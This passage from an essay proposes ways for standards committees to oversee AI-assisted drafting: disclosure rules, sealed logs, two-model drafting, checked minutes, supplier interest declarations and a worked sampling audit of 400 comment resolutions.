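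Recording the reason for a decision on a comment matters as much as recording who made it. In June 2026 ISO stopped requiring committees to give a reason when they mark a comment as "noted". This saves work on comments that need no reply, but it also makes it easier to set aside an inconvenient objection without explanation, even if the record shows who did so.

Logging everything automatically inside a licensed tool would take members little extra time. The main objection is privacy, because an expert's questions to a model might reveal a client's plans or the weakest compromise a country would accept. A committee could seal the logs and open them only for an audit or an appeal. The logs would still not capture text copied from a private chatbot, so the committee would also need people to declare such use.

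W3C's Credentials Community Group, which discusses digital credentials, debated a disclosure rule in April 2026. Its chairs already blocked bots from the mailing list, and they proposed three options for other work. The first banned models completely. The second allowed models and autonomous agents if people disclosed their use and a person approved the output. The third allowed models with human approval but banned autonomous agents.

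In a reply, Hardman (2026) objected to an agent that had been taking part under its own name while the person behind it stayed hidden, because the group could hold nobody accountable. Hardman saw much less of a problem with a known participant using a model for help. Phillip Long thought people should disclose any use beyond improving grammar, and warned that checking AI's work properly would take expensive infrastructure. Juan Casanova accepted that taking responsibility for a message mattered more than the tool used to write it. He still saw a good reason for disclosure, because readers' assumptions about how a human writer works may not hold for a model.

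Hameed quotes a message supporting disclosure combined with human accountability and a review before anyone merges a change into a draft. This seems the most useful form of disclosure. A disclosure label alone is weak protection, because declaring an interest can make some advisers more biased. Linking the label to a record lets someone go back and check the sentence.

### Positions first, then two drafts

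A committee could also ask members to write down their positions before they see any AI output. Farrell and Feng recommend this for individuals writing to the IETF, but applying it as a rule to whole committees is only a proposal. For a disputed clause, each member might send the secretariat three sentences giving their preferred option, their main reason and the evidence that would change their mind. The secretariat would release all the positions together, followed by the AI summary.

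Members could then see whether the summary had left out an objection. If several of them changed position after reading it, the chair could ask why. The record would only show where to ask, because people are often right to change their minds and the summary may contain something they hadn't known. The method would add perhaps half an hour's work per member for each clause, and people who have put a position in writing may become more reluctant to abandon it. Committees should probably keep it for questions they expect to argue about.

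Another proposal is two-model drafting, in which the secretariat would give the same sources and instructions to models from two unrelated suppliers, then show members both drafts with the differences marked. If one draft required an outside audit and the other only suggested it, the committee would know that the choice needed discussion. A supplier that had slanted its own model would not control the other draft.

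The method depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of omitting a serious objection. If their errors are independent, both will omit it only 1 per cent of the time. If they omit it for the same reason, such as a shared tendency to ignore short comments, the figure could be as high as 10 per cent, in which case the second draft would add nothing. The 11 models in the obesity exercise agreed almost every time, and several were related. Agreement between two drafts is therefore weak evidence that both are right, though differences between them are still useful to a committee.

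Running a second model takes little time compared with reading its output. Christopher Allen estimated on a W3C list that he spent about 80 per cent of his time with such tools compressing their output into the principles worth keeping. Two complete drafts of a long standard could easily overwhelm a volunteer committee. It would be more practical to compare only the disputed clauses, or to have the second model list what the first draft omitted.

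Under ISO and IEC's rules, members may not put drafts into tools they obtained themselves, so both models would have to come from ISO, IEC or a national member with permission. ISO would need to license a model from a second supplier, or national members would have to provide one.

### Minutes that people can still check

Many committees already approve their minutes, so this safeguard needs little new procedure. Boston University gives similar advice, telling staff to review summaries from Zoom's AI assistant before sending them to other attendees. ISO and IEC name Zoom as an example of a tool they might license. Caltech's guidance, *Zoom AI Companion*, warns that Zoom and outside AI suppliers may access and use data from the assistant. CERN's *AI companion* advises against using the assistant in confidential meetings or switching it on by default, although an arrangement with Zoom keeps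 CERN's data out of model training.

Members can properly check the minutes before approving them only if they have something better than memory to compare them with. ISO and IEC say that the secretary should preferably destroy a recording once the minutes have been approved. Until then, members can use it to settle a dispute about what happened. IEEE tells its officers to delete the recording once they have prepared the minutes, which may be before other members have read them. If the AI transcript left out an objection, the officers may already have deleted the best evidence of the omission.

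Keeping recordings until the minutes are approved would be a simple improvement, but people may speak less openly if a recording survives for weeks, and longer storage gives someone more time to leak it. It is therefore sensible to delete recordings after approval, and anyone who disputes the minutes should be able to delay the deletion.

ISO and IEC also let a participant have the recording switched off during a particular remark. This helps people speak candidly, but minutes that a model writes from the recording will omit the remark. Unless the secretary adds a note by hand, the most sensitive objection in the meeting may be the only one missing from the record.

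Members tend to check their own remarks first and may skim the rest. A secretariat could therefore send each objector the sentence that records their objection and ask them to confirm or correct it, which would take a few minutes per person. Cunningham and colleagues found that some models omitted many speakers from the middle of a debate, and this check would address that problem. It wouldn't show whether one argument takes up too much space in the minutes, so the chair should still read the whole text.

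### Suppliers, purchasing and outside audit

IEEE has strong rules about participants' interests. Participants must disclose their employer and any other affiliation at every standards activity. If ownership might matter, they must also name the ultimate parent, meaning any organisation that controls more than half of the affiliated company. Anyone who does not disclose gains no voting rights. Committees must watch for dominance by one organisation or interest, and no interest category may make up more than a third of a group that votes on a standard.

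Committees already apply these rules to people, but declaring interests for an AI tool is still mostly a proposal. A committee could list the company that sells the tool, the company that trained the model inside it, their owners, and any of their employees who sit on the committee. The health guideline checklist covers part of this by asking people to declare their stakes in AI tools. Without such a list, a ballot group could be balanced between producers, users and others while most of its members drafted their comments with one producer's assistant.

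The list would take little work to compile. But nearly every supplier of a capable model has an interest in a standard on AI, so even with declarations, a committee may have no disinterested supplier to choose. The committee can still avoid drafting a clause with a tool from a company that is arguing for that clause. It could also run an openly available model on its own computers. This would reduce the supplier's control over updates and stored data, but it would need technical staff and would not remove bias the model acquired in training.

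Independent procurement would give the choice of tool to someone who neither drafts the standard nor works for a supplier. IEEE has a comparable rule that requires competitive bids for meeting contracts where practical. The US Department of Transportation (2026) also has one, a July 2026 policy under which its offices must work with a central AI office to review the tools they already have before buying new ones. Neither rule is designed to find out whether a supplier wants to influence the buyer's standards, so a standards body would have to add that check. A central review also takes time and may be too expensive for a small medical society. Several societies could share one, but they might then all choose the same tool, which would recreate the single point of influence.

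Outside audits of AI-assisted decisions are also only a proposal, whereas financial audits are routine. IEEE committees with yearly income or spending of at least $250,000 must have a professional audit, and should choose an auditor who has no conflict of interest with their members. Committees must also hand over minutes, drafts, emails and other documents within 20 days if the IEEE programme manager asks for them. An audit of AI use could work in much the same way if the committee had kept the necessary records.

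Public agencies offer a partial example. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, notes that federal agencies must publish an inventory of how they use AI. It also quotes a federal advisory body's suggestion that openness can help insiders or outsiders review such systems. An auditor can learn from an inventory that an agency uses an AI model to sort comments, but still has to check whether the sorting was right.

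A full investigation like the one into the psychologists' guidelines would cost too much to do regularly, but auditing a sample is much cheaper.

### Checking 60 comments out of 400

Suppose a committee receives 400 comments on a draft and uses a model to sort them and propose how to resolve each one. The members accept almost all of the proposals. An outside auditor then picks 60 comments at random and compares each with the final text. A resolution counts as wrong if the committee misunderstood the comment, failed to make a promised change or rejected the comment for a reason that doesn't address it.

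If three of the 400 resolutions are wrong, the chance that all three are among the 340 the audit leaves out is 340/400 × 339/399 × 338/398, or about 61 per cent. The audit therefore finds at least one about 39 per cent of the time. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

| Wrong resolutions among the 400 | Chance that 60 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 96% |
| 10 | 81% |
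| 3 | 39% |
| 1 | 15% |

If 20 resolutions were wrong, the auditor would find three on average, enough to suggest that the model had a general problem and that somebody should check the rest. Finding none would be fairly good evidence against errors on that scale, but very weak evidence that nobody had changed one or two decisions on purpose.

Someone trying to steer a standard usually needs to make only a few changes. Rewriting one paragraph removed the restriction on causing distress from the psychologists' guidelines, and Dual EC's weakness depended on two constants. The auditor would have to check 253 of the 400 comments to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of three wrong resolutions. At 15 minutes each, that would take about 63 hours, compared with 15 hours for the original sample and 100 hours for all 400.

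These figures also hold only if the auditor recognises every mistake they check. A subtle change may look reasonable to someone outside the field. If the auditor overlooks half of the wrong resolutions they check, the chance of catching at least one of the three falls from 39 to 21 per cent. The auditor therefore needs help from a specialist, preferably one who took no part in resolving the comments.

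A better plan is to check every comment on the most important clauses. If 40 of the 400 comments concern the scope, the key definitions or the main requirements, the auditor could check all 40 plus 20 picked at random from the rest, which is the same amount of work. The audit would then be certain to include any wrong resolution among the 40. If 20 careless errors were scattered at random across all 400 comments, the chance of finding at least one would still be 96 per cent, because any choice of 60 comments would be equally likely to include them.

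Errors can cluster in a few clauses, and someone who knows which clauses will be fully checked may put a change in one that won't be. For example, a footnote that redefines a term can weaken a requirement ten pages away. The auditor should therefore keep the random sample of clauses, draw it only after the committee has finished, and add any clause whose meaning changed late in the process. Ordinary members should also be able to nominate clauses, since the secretariat may not know where a company has most to gain.

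The auditor also has to sample the original comments, because a model's table may have merged an engineer's specific objection with a general complaint. ISO's platform gives some users permission to delete other people's unresolved comments, so the final list may not include everything the committee received. Having someone outside the drafting process keep an unedited copy of the comments would solve both problems with little effort.

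Committees may find it harder to make time for an audit than to fund one. The committee writing Europe's AI standards plans to keep comment resolution "strictly timeboxed", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A committee that plans an audit only after the comments arrive will probably have to choose between the audit and the deadline. It should therefore reserve the hours in advance, and postpone a decisive clause if nobody has compared the comments on it with the final text.
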